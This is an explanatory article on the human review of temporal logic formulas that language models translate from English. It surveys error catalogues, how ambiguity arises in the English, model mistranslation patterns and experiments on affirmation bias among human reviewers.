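# Human review of machine-generated temporal logic formulas

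## What does a temporal logic formula say, and why must a person check it?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about how facts change over time, such as that something always holds, that it will hold at some later point, or that one thing holds until another does. Amir Pnueli proposed the best-known of these languages, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 as a tool for proving programs correct. Engineers now also use LTL formulas as goals for robot planners, as constraints on learning agents, and to monitor running software for violations.

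Most people who want a system to behave in a certain way cannot write the formula themselves, so they write English and a language model translates it. The translations are good, though far from reliable. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models released in 2025 fifteen requirements from software documents, ran each model five times on each requirement, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. On a single attempt, the best model, GPT 5.2, was right 83% of the time and the weakest, GPT 5-mini, 63%. Newer models should do better, but part of the problem is in the English, and a better translator does not remove it. A human reviewer still has to decide whether the formula means what the writer of the sentence meant.

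### Propositions, traces and operators

An LTL formula is built from atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each step. For a household robot, let k stand for "the robot is in the kitchen" and d for "the floor is dry". A trace is one possible run of the system, written as the list of propositions true at each step. In the trace {}, {}, {d}, {k, d}, …, the robot waits outside the kitchen for two steps while the floor is wet, the floor dries, and the robot then goes in. The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") combine propositions. The formula p → q fails only at a step where p is true and q is false, so it holds trivially wherever p is false.

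The truth of an atomic proposition on its own depends only on the first step of a trace. With temporal operators, a formula's truth can also depend on later steps. In the definitions below, T is a trace, T≫n is what remains of T after the first n steps are dropped, and φ and ψ are any formulas. The definitions of the four basic operators follow *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022).

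| Formula | Read as | Trace T satisfies it when |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always φ | T≫n satisfies φ for every n ≥ 0 |
| F φ | eventually φ | T≫n satisfies φ for some n ≥ 0 |
| X φ | next φ | T≫1 satisfies φ |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | T≫n satisfies ψ for some n ≥ 0, and T≫m satisfies φ for every m < n |

Because n may be 0, the present counts as part of the future. F d therefore holds if the floor is already dry, and ¬k U d then holds wherever the robot is. Once the right side of an until formula has come true, the left side may be true or false. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the teaching example "not(cookie) until homework-done", which allows the child to eat a cookie or not once the homework is done.

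The order of nested operators matters. F G d means that the floor eventually becomes dry and stays dry forever, while G F d means that it is dry infinitely often, perhaps with wet spells in between. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) gives a small but realistic specification for two processes that share a resource, G(r₀ → F g₀) ∧ G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G¬(g₀ ∧ g₁). It requires that every request r eventually gets its grant g and that the two processes never hold a grant at the same time.

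The U in the table is the strong until, which requires its right side to come true at some point. The weak until, written W, drops that requirement, so φ W ψ is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. English uses "until" for both, and someone who says "Wait here until I call" has not promised to call. Published explanations of U are often no clearer. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a U b as true if a is true at least until b becomes true, which a reader could just as easily take to mean W. The template in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) translates U as "φ₁ holds until φ₂ holds", which is ambiguous in the same way. Even De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, explain U in an English sentence that puts the two operands the wrong way round compared with their formal clause.

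The definitions above assume traces that never end, but a robot's errand does end. De Giacomo and Vardi keep the syntax and change the meaning for finite traces, so that F φ requires φ to hold by the last step, and X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step. G F d and F G d, which differ on infinite traces, then both mean "the floor is dry at the last step". ¬X d and X ¬d are equivalent on infinite traces, but at the last step of a finite trace the first is true and the second is false. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues test their respondents on this difference in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. A common alternative, which Bauer and Haslum study in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, is to repeat the last state forever, which preserves all the standard equivalences.

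The verdict on a formula can depend on the convention used. Suppose the robot has stayed outside for ten steps and the floor is still wet. If the run ends there, ¬k U d is false under either finite convention, but if the run continues, the formula is still undecided because the floor may dry at step eleven.

Two formulas are equivalent when exactly the same traces satisfy both, as with G d and ¬F ¬d. Software can check equivalence, and *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), for instance, scores translations with the equivalence checker in Spot, a toolkit for LTL. Because equivalent formulas can be written differently, a reviewer can conclude very little from a difference in wording. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model on a single attempt and also the least likely to write the same formula twice, partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways.

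### Adding thresholds and deadlines

Many requirements concern measured quantities and clock time. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for these requirements in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. Its basic statements compare a signal with a number, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) defines G with an interval from a to b, evaluated at time t, as requiring its formula to hold at every moment from t+a to t+b. F with the same interval requires its formula to hold at one or more of those moments.

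In a later article Maler and Ničković use a stabilisation requirement as their example: when a trigger rises, the absolute value of a signal x must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. Writing F≤600 for "at some moment in the next 600 units" and G≤300 for "throughout the next 300", this becomes

G(rise → F≤600 G≤300 (|x| < 1)).

Swapping the two inner operators while leaving the bounds in place gives G(rise → G≤600 F≤300 (|x| < 1)). A signal whose magnitude dips below 1 for an instant every 250 time units satisfies this formula without ever settling. *ReasonSTL* (2026) notes that small structural or numerical errors change what an STL specification means. STL also has a quantitative reading, called robustness, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula, but a high robustness score doesn't help if the formula has the wrong threshold.

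### One instruction, four formulas

Suppose that several attempts to translate the instruction "Do not enter the kitchen until the floor is dry" have produced four candidate formulas.

| Candidate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A | ¬k U d | The floor becomes dry at some point, and the robot stays out until then. |
| B | (¬k U d) ∨ G¬k | The robot stays out until the floor is first dry; if that never happens, it stays out forever. |
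| C | G(k → F d) | Whenever the robot is in the kitchen, the floor is dry then or at some later step. |
| D | G(¬d → ¬k) | At every step when the floor is wet, the robot is out of the kitchen. |

A is too strong because it requires the floor to dry as well as constraining the robot. In a house with a permanent leak, a robot that waits in the hall forever still violates A. Using A as a planner's goal can also lead to results nobody asked for. A planner with no means of drying the floor will report that no plan is guaranteed to work, and one that has the means may send the robot to fetch a fan.

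C includes the right events but doesn't require them to happen in the right order. It allows the robot to cross a wet floor as long as the floor dries afterwards, which the instruction was meant to prevent.

B and D are both defensible. They agree until the floor is first dry, but differ if it gets wet again. Under B, the floor has to be dry only once and the ban then ends for good, as in "don't open the parcel until your birthday". D brings the ban back whenever the floor is wet, much as "don't cross until the light is green" applies again at every red light. The kitchen sentence could mean either, depending on whether the speaker was thinking of this morning's mopping or of wet floors in general.

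D is stricter, since every run that satisfies D also satisfies B (and C), but that does not settle which formula to choose. Under D the robot can never go in to mop up a later spill, and if someone drops a glass of water while the robot is at the sink, the run violates D immediately, whatever the robot does next.

Using k is also a choice, because the sentence is about entering the kitchen and k means being in it. A robot that starts the day in the kitchen on a wet floor violates A, B and D at the first step without having entered. A more literal translation of the standing rule would be G((¬k ∧ X k) → X d), which restricts only the step from outside to inside.

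Such ambiguity is common. Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate automatically, and at least 9 of the resulting 36 were ambiguous. In *LTLGuard*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) later ran their own system on the same sentences. After they removed overlapping examples from its retrieval data, the system matched the expert's intended formula on 50.0% of the sentences, and on 63.9% when plausible alternative readings also counted. The difference is five sentences for which the system's formula is an error under the stricter score, although somebody could well have meant it.

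### What automatic checks leave open

Several kinds of software can examine a formula, and none of them can choose between B and D.

A parser checks syntax, and all four candidates are well formed. Andresel and colleagues constrain the model during generation so that it mostly produces valid LTL. On a set of 70 requirements, 97.1% of the formulas from their best configuration parsed and 78.6% had the expected meaning. On the 36 harder sentences, again without overlapping examples, 97.2% parsed and 50.0% had the expected meaning. Valid syntax is evidently easier to achieve than correct translation.

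A satisfiability checker determines whether any trace satisfies a formula. This catches contradictions, but all four candidates pass because a robot that stays out of a dry kitchen satisfies every one of them. The check is more useful on sets of requirements. Andresel and colleagues tried three that conflict: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The checker found the set unsatisfiable. When they reworded the second as "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as "there are never any requests", and this mistranslation made the set unsatisfiable again. They count this as evidence that the check exposes translation errors. It does for an engineer who reads which parts conflict, but the verdict alone was the same for the right translation and the wrong one. Without the third requirement, both versions would have been satisfiable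 and the checker would have flagged neither.

A model checker takes a description of the system and searches all its runs for one that violates the formula. Suppose a controller keeps the robot in the hall until the floor is first dry and does not check the floor after that. The model checker will pass it against B and produce a counterexample against D. Both results are correct. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues point out that there are no safeguards at this stage if the user has misunderstood the property, because the tool applies whatever property it receives. The same is true of synthesis, in which software builds a controller from the formula.

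A language model can also act as judge. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses one prompt to translate an STL formula back into English and a second to rate, from 0 to 100, how well the translation matches the original sentence in logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning. Such a judge might well catch C. But it compares the translation with the original sentence, and B and D are both fair readings of that sentence.

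Engineers distinguish verification from validation, and *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) takes both terms from the IEEE's software standard. Verification checks a system against its stated requirements, and simulation or mathematical proof is often enough. Validation checks whether the product "solves the right problems" and serves its intended use, which makes it a question about people. Validating a generated formula means judging whether it expresses the intention behind the sentence.

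Hurley and colleagues call a specification invalid if some behaviour satisfies it but violates the user's intent. C fails this test. If the speaker meant B, A passes, because B allows every run that A allows, but A is still wrong because it forbids some acceptable runs. A reviewer of translations therefore has to look both for runs that the formula wrongly allows and for runs that it wrongly forbids. The reviewer can't compare the formula with a correct answer because, as Andresel and colleagues note, informal requirements have no authoritative formal counterpart. The speaker may not have thought about a second mopping until somebody asks.

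### The review loop

In nl2spec, a tool by Cosler and colleagues, the user enters a sentence and the model returns a formula with sub-translations, each pairing a fragment of the sentence with the part of the formula that translates it. The user adds, deletes or edits pairs, the tool queries the model again with the changes, and the cycle repeats until the user approves the formula. In general terms, the loop has five stages: sentence, generated formula, presentation, verdict and correction.

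The loop ends only when the reviewer approves a formula, and it ends even if the approval is mistaken. If the model returns A and the reviewer accepts it, every later tool will treat A as the requirement. Much therefore depends on what the reviewer sees at the presentation stage. Newcomb and Ochoa doubt that developers without training in temporal logic can judge a formula unaided.

The simplest presentation is the formula alone, which the reviewer must interpret without help. A back-translation is an English sentence produced from the formula, which the reviewer compares with the original. In an explanation, typically a paragraph or two, the model describes why the formula is supposed to fit. Sub-translations break the comparison into pieces that the reviewer can check and edit one at a time. Example traces are particular runs that satisfy or violate the formula, shown as lists of steps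 or as a timeline. A distinguishing trace is a run that some candidate formulas allow and others forbid, and the reviewer decides only whether that run should be acceptable. For example, may the robot go back in after the floor has been mopped a second time and is still wet? With structured English, such as NASA's FRETish, the reviewer reads a restricted sentence instead of the formula, and that sentence has one fixed translation into logic.

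## What mistakes does a reviewer have to find?

However a tool presents a formula, the reviewer's job is to notice when it is wrong. A group at Brown University and its collaborators have spent several years collecting wrong answers from students and researchers, and the same few errors recur.

### A working catalogue

The letters r, g and b stand for a red, a green and a blue light being on. The last step of each trace repeats forever. The final column also shows whether the wrong formula allows that trace when it should forbid it, or forbids it when it should allow it.

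| Error | Sentence | Wrong formula | Right formula | Trace that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing outer G | Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later. | r → F b | G(r → F b) | {}, {r}, {}, … wrongly allowed |
| Missing inner G | Once the alarm (a) sounds, the door stays locked (l). | G(a → l) | G(a → G l) | {a, l}, {}, … wrongly allowed |
| Added G | Green is on for zero or more steps, then goes off and stays off. | (G g) U (G ¬g) | g U (G ¬g) | {g}, {g}, {}, … wrongly forbidden |
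| F taken to mean the first time | Red is on at exactly one step. | F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r) | {r}, {}, {r}, {}, … wrongly allowed |
| Strong until for weak | The robot won't leave the dock (o = out) until its battery is full (f). | ¬o U f | ¬o W f | {}, … wrongly forbidden |
| Until taken to end its left side | The motor is on (m) until the robot arrives (t), and then it is off. | m U t | m U (t ∧ ¬m) | {m}, {m, t}, {m}, … wrongly allowed |
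| Wrong nesting | Green is on for zero or more steps, then goes off and stays off. | G F ¬g | g U (G ¬g) | {g}, {}, {g}, {} and so on, alternating; wrongly allowed |
| Wrong precedence | At the next step, red and blue are both on. | X r ∧ b | X(r ∧ b) | {b}, {r}, {}, … wrongly allowed |
| Wrong order of events | Visit the lab (p) and then the office (q). | F p ∧ F q | F(p ∧ F q) | {q}, {p}, {}, … wrongly allowed |
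| Off by one step | Red is on at exactly one step. | ¬r U (r ∧ G ¬r) | ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r) | {}, {r}, {}, … wrongly forbidden |
| X taken to cover a stretch | Red cannot stay on for three steps in a row. | G ¬X X X r | G ¬(r ∧ X r ∧ X X r) | {}, {}, {}, {r}, {}, … wrongly forbidden |
| Wrong time bounds | After 5 seconds, keep the speed v below 30 for 10 seconds. | G[5,10] (v < 30) | G[5,15] (v < 30) | v is 20 until second 12, then 40; wrongly allowed |

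Many of the wrong formulas are real answers from people in the studies. For example, novices gave G ¬X X X r in eleven answers, which bans red from the fourth step onwards but leaves the first three steps free. The row on time bounds is only an illustration, because the studies below all concern LTL and nobody in them had to write an interval.

Nine of the twelve wrong formulas allow a run that the sentence rules out. Seven of those nine also allow every run that the sentence permits, which makes them hard to spot. For example, r → F b holds on every permitted run, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking the formula against a run that the sentence rules out. A satisfiability checker would flag only one formula in the table, ¬r U (r ∧ G ¬r), which requires red to be on and off at the same step.

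The mistake with F is subtle enough that even specialists make it. F(r ∧ X G ¬r) is true if red is on at some step and stays off afterward, no matter how many times it came on before. Greenman and colleagues describe people who write this as wanting an "eager" F that refers only to the first red step. They found the same assumption in a published robotics paper and in several talks.

### How often people make these mistakes

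The 2022 study grew out of a research talk. While introducing LTL, a roboticist made a mistake that neither they nor a fairly knowledgeable audience noticed. Two audience members wondered how common this was, and with two colleagues they ran four rounds of questions between spring 2020 and spring 2022.

In the first round, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them, so that the researchers' blind spots would not limit the findings. This produced 15 suspected misconceptions. In the second round, 57 students in the next year's course answered 19 questions, and in the third, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL answered nine each. In the fourth, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud as they worked through a similar survey, which helped separate misunderstandings from slips.

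From the second round on, participants had three tasks: say whether a trace satisfies a formula, put a formula into English, and write a formula for an English sentence. Writing formulas was harder than reading them. The second-round students got 47% of the written formulas wrong and 23% of the English paraphrases, the researchers 28% and 15%, and the fourth-round students 47% and 24%.

Those reading figures may overstate how well people understood the formulas. Someone can give an acceptable translation of r U g, "red is on until green is on", without understanding U. The trace questions were partly meant to detect this.

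The next table totals the main errors that Greenman and colleagues counted in the last three rounds. One answer can contain several errors, and the counts depend on the questions, so the table is better for comparing rows within a column than for comparing columns.

| Error | Judging a trace (728 answers) | Formula to English (427) | English to formula (398) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G missing or added | 4 | 22 | 64 |
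| Strong until confused with weak | 40 | 34 | 2 |
| Until taken to end its left side | 11 | 21 | 0 |
| Right condition at the wrong step | 8 | 24 | 17 |
| F missing or added | 14 | 5 | 13 |
| Some other constraint left out | 4 | 7 | 42 |

People mostly err by forgetting G when they write formulas and by misreading U when they read them. Half of the second-round students and nine of the eleven in the fourth round took U to be the weak until. The study's summary of the reading task lists conditions at the wrong step as the most common error, but its counts show that mistaking U for the weak until was more common. The reading columns matter more for a reviewer, who reads formulas that something else has written.

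Another 19 written formulas were correct for a reading of the sentence that the researchers had not intended. For instance, some respondents took "Blue will turn on" to require a change from off to on, but the researchers meant only that blue would be on now or later. Better wording removed nearly all of these answers in later rounds.

The study is limited because three of the four rounds used students from one course at one university, the formulas were short, and no participant had a solver. But the researchers who took part made the same kinds of errors as the students, though fewer of them, and the errors persisted when the notation changed and when the subject changed from lights to a locomotive.

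In a 2024 follow-up, Greenman and colleagues collected more than 3,000 further answers. They tested 40 students and 24 researchers on finite traces, and surveyed novices in an embedded systems course on ordinary LTL. Judging traces was again the easiest of the three tasks and writing formulas the hardest. The researchers got 8% of the trace judgements wrong, 20% of the descriptions and 34% of the written formulas. Most of them were at or connected with a symposium on finite-trace logics, and some had a 15-minute limit.

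The eager reading of F appeared again in the follow-up, in 24 answers from 14 people. The follow-up also found errors that matter for any task that ends. For example, G(r → X(¬r ∧ X r)) works for a blinking light on an infinite trace, but no finite trace in which red ever comes on can satisfy it, because each red step requires another red step two steps later. Seven answers got this wrong. Someone reviewing a formula for a robot's errand should therefore check what it requires at the last step, particularly if it contains X.

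*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that the same group has since built from its catalogue. The tutor uses rules that turn a correct formula into the wrong ones a learner is likely to choose, such as deleting a G or replacing F with G. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. Of the wrong answers, 29% came from assuming or overlooking a G, 24% from taking other constraints for granted, and 19% from wrong or unnecessary temporal operators.

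These percentages measure the natural frequency of errors less well than they seem to. The tutor picks questions based on each learner's past mistakes, so common errors get more chances to appear. Its rule for the weak until replaces α U β with (α U β) ∧ F β, but the two are equivalent, so the rule can never produce a wrong answer for learners to choose.

Greenman and colleagues, who compiled the catalogue, made mistakes about a few short formulas themselves. Their 2022 paper calls (G r) U ¬r unsatisfiable, though any trace with red off at the first step satisfies it. It also describes F(r → X G ¬r) as requiring red to stay off after some red step. The implication is true wherever red is off, so the formula only requires red to be off at least once. Their code book lists F x as a wrong answer where ¬x U x was expected, but the two are equivalent, since if x ever happens there is a first time.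 The tutor paper repeats the example. These mistakes don't undermine the findings, but they show that careful reading by experts isn't fully reliable.

### How English contributes

Some of these errors may start with the English sentence rather than the logic. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, Gordon re-examined the wrong formulas from the third and fourth rounds and found that 12 of the 25 student mistakes and 12 of the 15 expert mistakes would make sense if the writer had misjudged what the English implied.

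Gordon draws on pragmatics, the part of linguistics that studies what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. The usual test for this extra meaning is whether a speaker can cancel it without contradiction. For example, "She found the key and opened the door" suggests that she found the key first, but a speaker can add "though not in that order". Four phenomena appeared in the data.

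**Habitual sentences** describe something that happens every time, but English often uses the same words for a single occasion. "The door will open when you approach" could mean every visit or only the next one. A writer who has the single occasion in mind, or who assumes the formula applies every time by default, leaves out the outer G. This was by far the most common factor, with 8 expert mistakes and 10 student mistakes.

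**Conjunction buttressing** means treating "and" as "and then". One expert wrote ¬r U (r ∧ G ¬r) for a light that is on exactly once, as though the part after ∧ applied one step later. Three expert mistakes fit this pattern.

**Implication buttressing** is the same mistake with "if". Two students' mistakes fit this pattern. One of their formulas contained G(r → G ¬r), which would be correct if "then" meant "from the next step on". In LTL, the inner G includes the current step, so red can never occur.

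**Narrative time** is the way a story moves the present forward as it goes. One expert wrote F r → X(¬r ∧ X r) for a sentence saying that whenever red is on, it goes off for one step and then comes back. In a story, mentioning the red light would move "now" to the moment it came on, but in LTL both sides of the arrow start from the same step.

In 23 of the 24 cases, the writer left out of the formula something that the English implied. In the remaining case, the writer added an implication that nobody intended.

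This result is uncertain because Gordon did all the labelling alone, and the data don't show whether a mistake had a linguistic cause or was a simple slip. The breakdown by sentence attributes four expert mistakes to the fifth sentence but gives them only two labels. If the labels are right, the expert total is ten at most, which is still two thirds. The habitual cases are more doubtful. Seven of the 18 come from sentences that begin with "Whenever", and few English speakers would take that to mean "once". Gordon replies that "whenever" can pick out a single unknown occasion, as in "Whenever Tom commits that fix I must merge". This is possible, but someone who drops the G after "whenever" may just have forgotten that a bare LTL formula applies only to the first step.

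The "and then" cases are more convincing, because adding the extra step where English would imply it makes the wrong formulas right. They also suggest that a reviewer should slow down at words such as "and", "then", "when" and "until".

### What language models get wrong

In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose language models translate 306 sentences derived from the Brown group's data and 141 from textbooks and similar sources into temporal logic. They used the model checker NuSMV to compare each translation with a reference formula. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier and the overall scores are low, so the error types are more useful now than the error rates.

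The main problem was scope. Models chose plausible operators but misplaced them or nested them wrongly. For a phrase like "after the last state in which x holds", the formula often applied to the wrong part of the run. Models also swapped G and F and made precedence mistakes. On average, their propositions matched the reference 57% of the time and their operators 37%, though a mismatch isn't always an error, since different operators can express the same thing.

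Models had similar trouble when judging traces. They handled single operators such as F x or G x reliably and did worse with repeated X or with F and G nested together. They often failed on X X X X F x, which only requires x at the fifth step or later. This resembles the novices' difficulty with X, although the cause may well be different.

Models also made errors when choosing propositions. Given "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute", some models turned the whole sentence into one proposition, which hides both negations and the "and". Danso and colleagues found that having the model choose its own propositions usually lowered accuracy on 56 security requirements but hardly changed it on a sample of the Brown sentences. Scope remained the largest problem in both datasets.

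It would help reviewers to know whether models tend to write formulas that are too strong or too weak. In the results of Danso and colleagues, too-weak formulas were probably more common, although the paper reports a slight tendency towards too strong. By the definitions printed with the main results, the model's formula was weaker when the reference formula implied it but not the reverse, and this happened more often than the opposite. The gap is wider in a later run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Brown sentences. With no examples in the prompt, the percentages work out at 25 equivalent formulas out of 54, 14 that were strictly too weak, 4 that were strictly too strong and 11 that were none of these. The direction is not certain because one summary table in the paper swaps the labels.

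### Where models and reviewers may fail together

Review would catch most of a model's mistakes if they were unlike the reviewer's own. An error is dangerous when the model writes a formula that doesn't match the intended meaning and the reviewer misreads the formula as having that meaning.

The missing outer G is probably the clearest example. When Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate r → X X X r into English, 8 of the 57 second-round students and 4 of the 11 fourth-round students described it as a rule that always holds, as if the formula began with G. Four of the researchers did too. If a model drops the G when translating a sentence that begins with "Whenever", these readers will read the G in without noticing and approve the formula. Danso and colleagues seem to do this themselves when they give ¬(x₁ ∧ x₂) as the usual translation of "No more than one thread can have the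 lock", since in LTL that formula prevents a clash only at the first step.

The until operator, U, carries a similar risk. A model that writes ¬o U f for the robot in its dock adds a requirement that the battery will fill, and someone who reads U as the weak until will miss it. Prasad and colleagues use the motor sentence to illustrate the opposite problem, in which the reader adds a requirement. A reader who assumes that U makes its left side false once the right side holds will accept m U t even if the motor has to stop on arrival. Danso and colleagues do not count errors with until separately, so it is unclear how often models make either mistake, but the human data show that reviewers would have trouble catching them.

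A reviewer could miss the eager F mistake in the same way. Someone who believes that F picks out the first red step will read F(r ∧ X G ¬r) as "exactly once", and specialists have held that belief.

None of these studies gave people a model's wrong formulas and recorded which ones they approved, so the overlap is inferred from two separate sets of errors. Gordon also treats it as a reasonable assumption, expecting reviewers to struggle where translators do and models to have weaknesses similar to people's. The comparison is also biased because the Brown sentences came from a search for questions that people get wrong, so a model tested on them will inevitably make some of its errors in the same places. However, the models did about equally well on the textbook sentences, where 25% of their formulas were equivalent, compared with 24% on the Brown sentences.

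The human data don't cover mistakes in how propositions are defined. Every respondent in the Brown studies worked with fixed facts such as "the red light is on", so nobody had to notice a mistake such as defining k as being in the kitchen when the sentence was about entering it. A reviewer of a generated formula has to catch these mistakes, and should read the definitions of the propositions before the formula.

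## Can people tell a right formula from a wrong one by reading it?

Researchers often recommend temporal logic as readable. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence of this by searching a citation database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the papers they found, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited social-science research to support the claim, and none reported an experiment in which anyone other than the paper's own authors tried to interpret the formulas. As a simple case from this literature, Siu and colleagues quote a formula that combines G[470,491](z < 1.69) with two more conditions of the same kind.

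### Judging specifications for a game

Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers that includes the general public and others from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw a grid with a blue team, a flag and sometimes red opponents that never moved, along with an STL specification for blue's plans. To win, blue had to avoid red, reach a flag and bring it home. The participant then chose one of three answers:

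- the specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins;
- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Suppose a specification requires blue to reach the flag and avoid red, but doesn't require it to return home. Blue can satisfy the specification without winning, so the third answer is right.

All participants first learned the rules and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. They then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60, rating their confidence each time. They received $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, with a bonus for the best score.

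Participants got 13.6 of the 30 specifications right on average (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to get 15 right, slightly more than the average participant.

The experiment also compared three ways of showing a specification: the raw formula; English text that replaced each symbol with words, put each proposition on its own line and indented the nested parts; and a decision tree with the propositions as its nodes. Participants tended to prefer the text, and several said it helped to see what the symbols meant, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The text version contained no symbols, so forgetting what they mean can't be the only reason people make mistakes.

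Complexity had no significant effect either, although accuracy fell slightly as formulas grew. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. Siu and colleagues describe them as short compared with what most mobile robots would need, so the experiment doesn't rule out that greater length reduces accuracy.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored modestly higher. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.279, so differences in familiarity account for about 8% of the variation in ranks. Participants rated their own familiarity, and some rated it too high, for instance by counting everyday arithmetic as formal logic. The experimenters lowered some ratings after reading participants' explanations but raised none. Familiarity was a significant predictor of score with or without these corrections.

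### Affirmation bias

Participants judged valid specifications much more accurately than invalid ones. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications (Cohen's d = 0.82, meaning 0.82 standard deviations), but wrong more often than right, and by a larger margin, about those that allowed blue to lose (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is.

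High accuracy on valid specifications is poor evidence that people understood them, because someone who approves nearly every specification will also do well on the valid ones.

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the example without the trip home, it is easy to picture blue taking the flag and carrying it back. That plan satisfies the specification and wins, but the question was about all the plans. Siu and colleagues also cite older psychological research in which people took longer to process negative information than positive. The data can't distinguish these explanations from a simpler one, that people who were unsure picked "valid".

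Formal methods training may not remove the bias. The 13 participants who rated themselves familiar with the field did not differ significantly from the other 49 in how often they chose each answer. With only 13 people, though, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

To see whether the affirmation bias appears elsewhere, Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace judgements that Greenman and colleagues had collected from people who knew some LTL. Those participants did much better overall. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones except in the last round, on traces that violated the formula. That exception fits the bias, but the last round had only eleven students, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence. The task was also easier, because each question concerned a single trace and had only two possible answers.

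### Confidence is little help

A reviewer who makes mistakes is still useful if they know when they are unsure, because someone else can check the doubtful cases. The participants in this experiment mostly lacked that awareness. They were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but the difference, though statistically significant, was tiny (d = 0.09).

Among the 49 less familiar participants the difference was slightly larger (d = 0.123). The 13 familiar participants were very confident throughout, with no significant difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. This is a problem for anyone who plans to send difficult formulas to experts, who would probably make fewer mistakes but whose confidence would not help identify them. The group is small and may never have practised this kind of checking. Siu and colleagues note that formal methods researchers usually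 work with specifications at a higher level, and wonder whether people trained in auditing or quality assurance, who look for ways to break rules, would do better.

### How much harder was this than reviewing a translation?

The capture-the-flag task differs from reviewing a translated sentence in ways that probably lowered the scores. Participants had to understand the formula, work out which plans it allowed on a particular grid, and decide whether all of those plans won. A reviewer checking a formula against a sentence doesn't have to solve a game. Most participants were also new to the notation, and all were new to the task. In a follow-up by Hurley and colleagues, average accuracy on a similar validation task was higher, at 65%.

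The game was easier than real review in one respect, because participants did not have to catch formulas that were merely too strong, like candidate A in the kitchen example. A specification counted as valid if at least one plan satisfied it and every plan that satisfied it won, even if the specification ruled out many other winning plans.

The experiment also used an artificial mix of cases, with half of the specifications invalid. Participants had no experience with the system from which to judge how often to expect an invalid one. A reviewer who has seen a translator succeed many times in a row may well approve its formulas more readily, but this experiment cannot show by how much.

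### What trained readers of Z got wrong

Older experiments with the Z notation help separate lack of training from the other difficulties. Z describes software using set theory and logic. It has no temporal operators, but it shares connectives such as "and", "not" and "if … then" with LTL.

In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1998) tested 120 people who knew Z and had some training in logic. They averaged 4.6 years of experience with Z, and 35 rated themselves expert. In the experiment on "if … then", participants read a rule and a fact and chose what followed, with "nothing" as one option. The table restates the four kinds of inference with the rule "if the floor is wet, the robot is out of the kitchen".

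| Fact | Tempting conclusion | Does it follow? | Participants correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is wet. | The robot is out. | Yes | 98% |
| The robot is in the kitchen. | The floor is dry. | Yes | 83% |
| The floor is dry. | The robot is in the kitchen. | No | 85% |
| The robot is out. | The floor is wet. | No | 73% |

The paper's ranking gives the last two percentages the other way round. Its labels are probably swapped, because the last inference is the hardest in both the paper's statistical model and its discussion.

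These scores are good for people but too low for a safety check. Participants also tended to draw the same wrong conclusions, so Vinter and colleagues warn that a team reviewing a specification together could overlook such an error.

Participants in this experiment scored 90% with realistic material, such as a reactor or a library, and 79% with abstract material, such as colours and shapes. In the other experiments, however, participants often gave better answers with the abstract versions. Realistic names let people use what they know about the world, which helps when the specification agrees with that knowledge and can mislead them when it doesn't. Participants with realistic material showed signs of this "belief bias". A reviewer who reads wet_floor and in_kitchen may likewise assume the formula states the sensible rule without checking.

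Experience mattered more here than in the capture-the-flag experiment. Accuracy correlated with years of using Z (0.41) and with self-rated expertise (0.45). In *Evaluating formal specifications*, the thesis behind this work, Vinter (1998) concludes that both the reader's experience and the wording of the specification influence how people reason about it. Siu and colleagues read the thesis as showing that short courses helped people read Z but not interpret it correctly.

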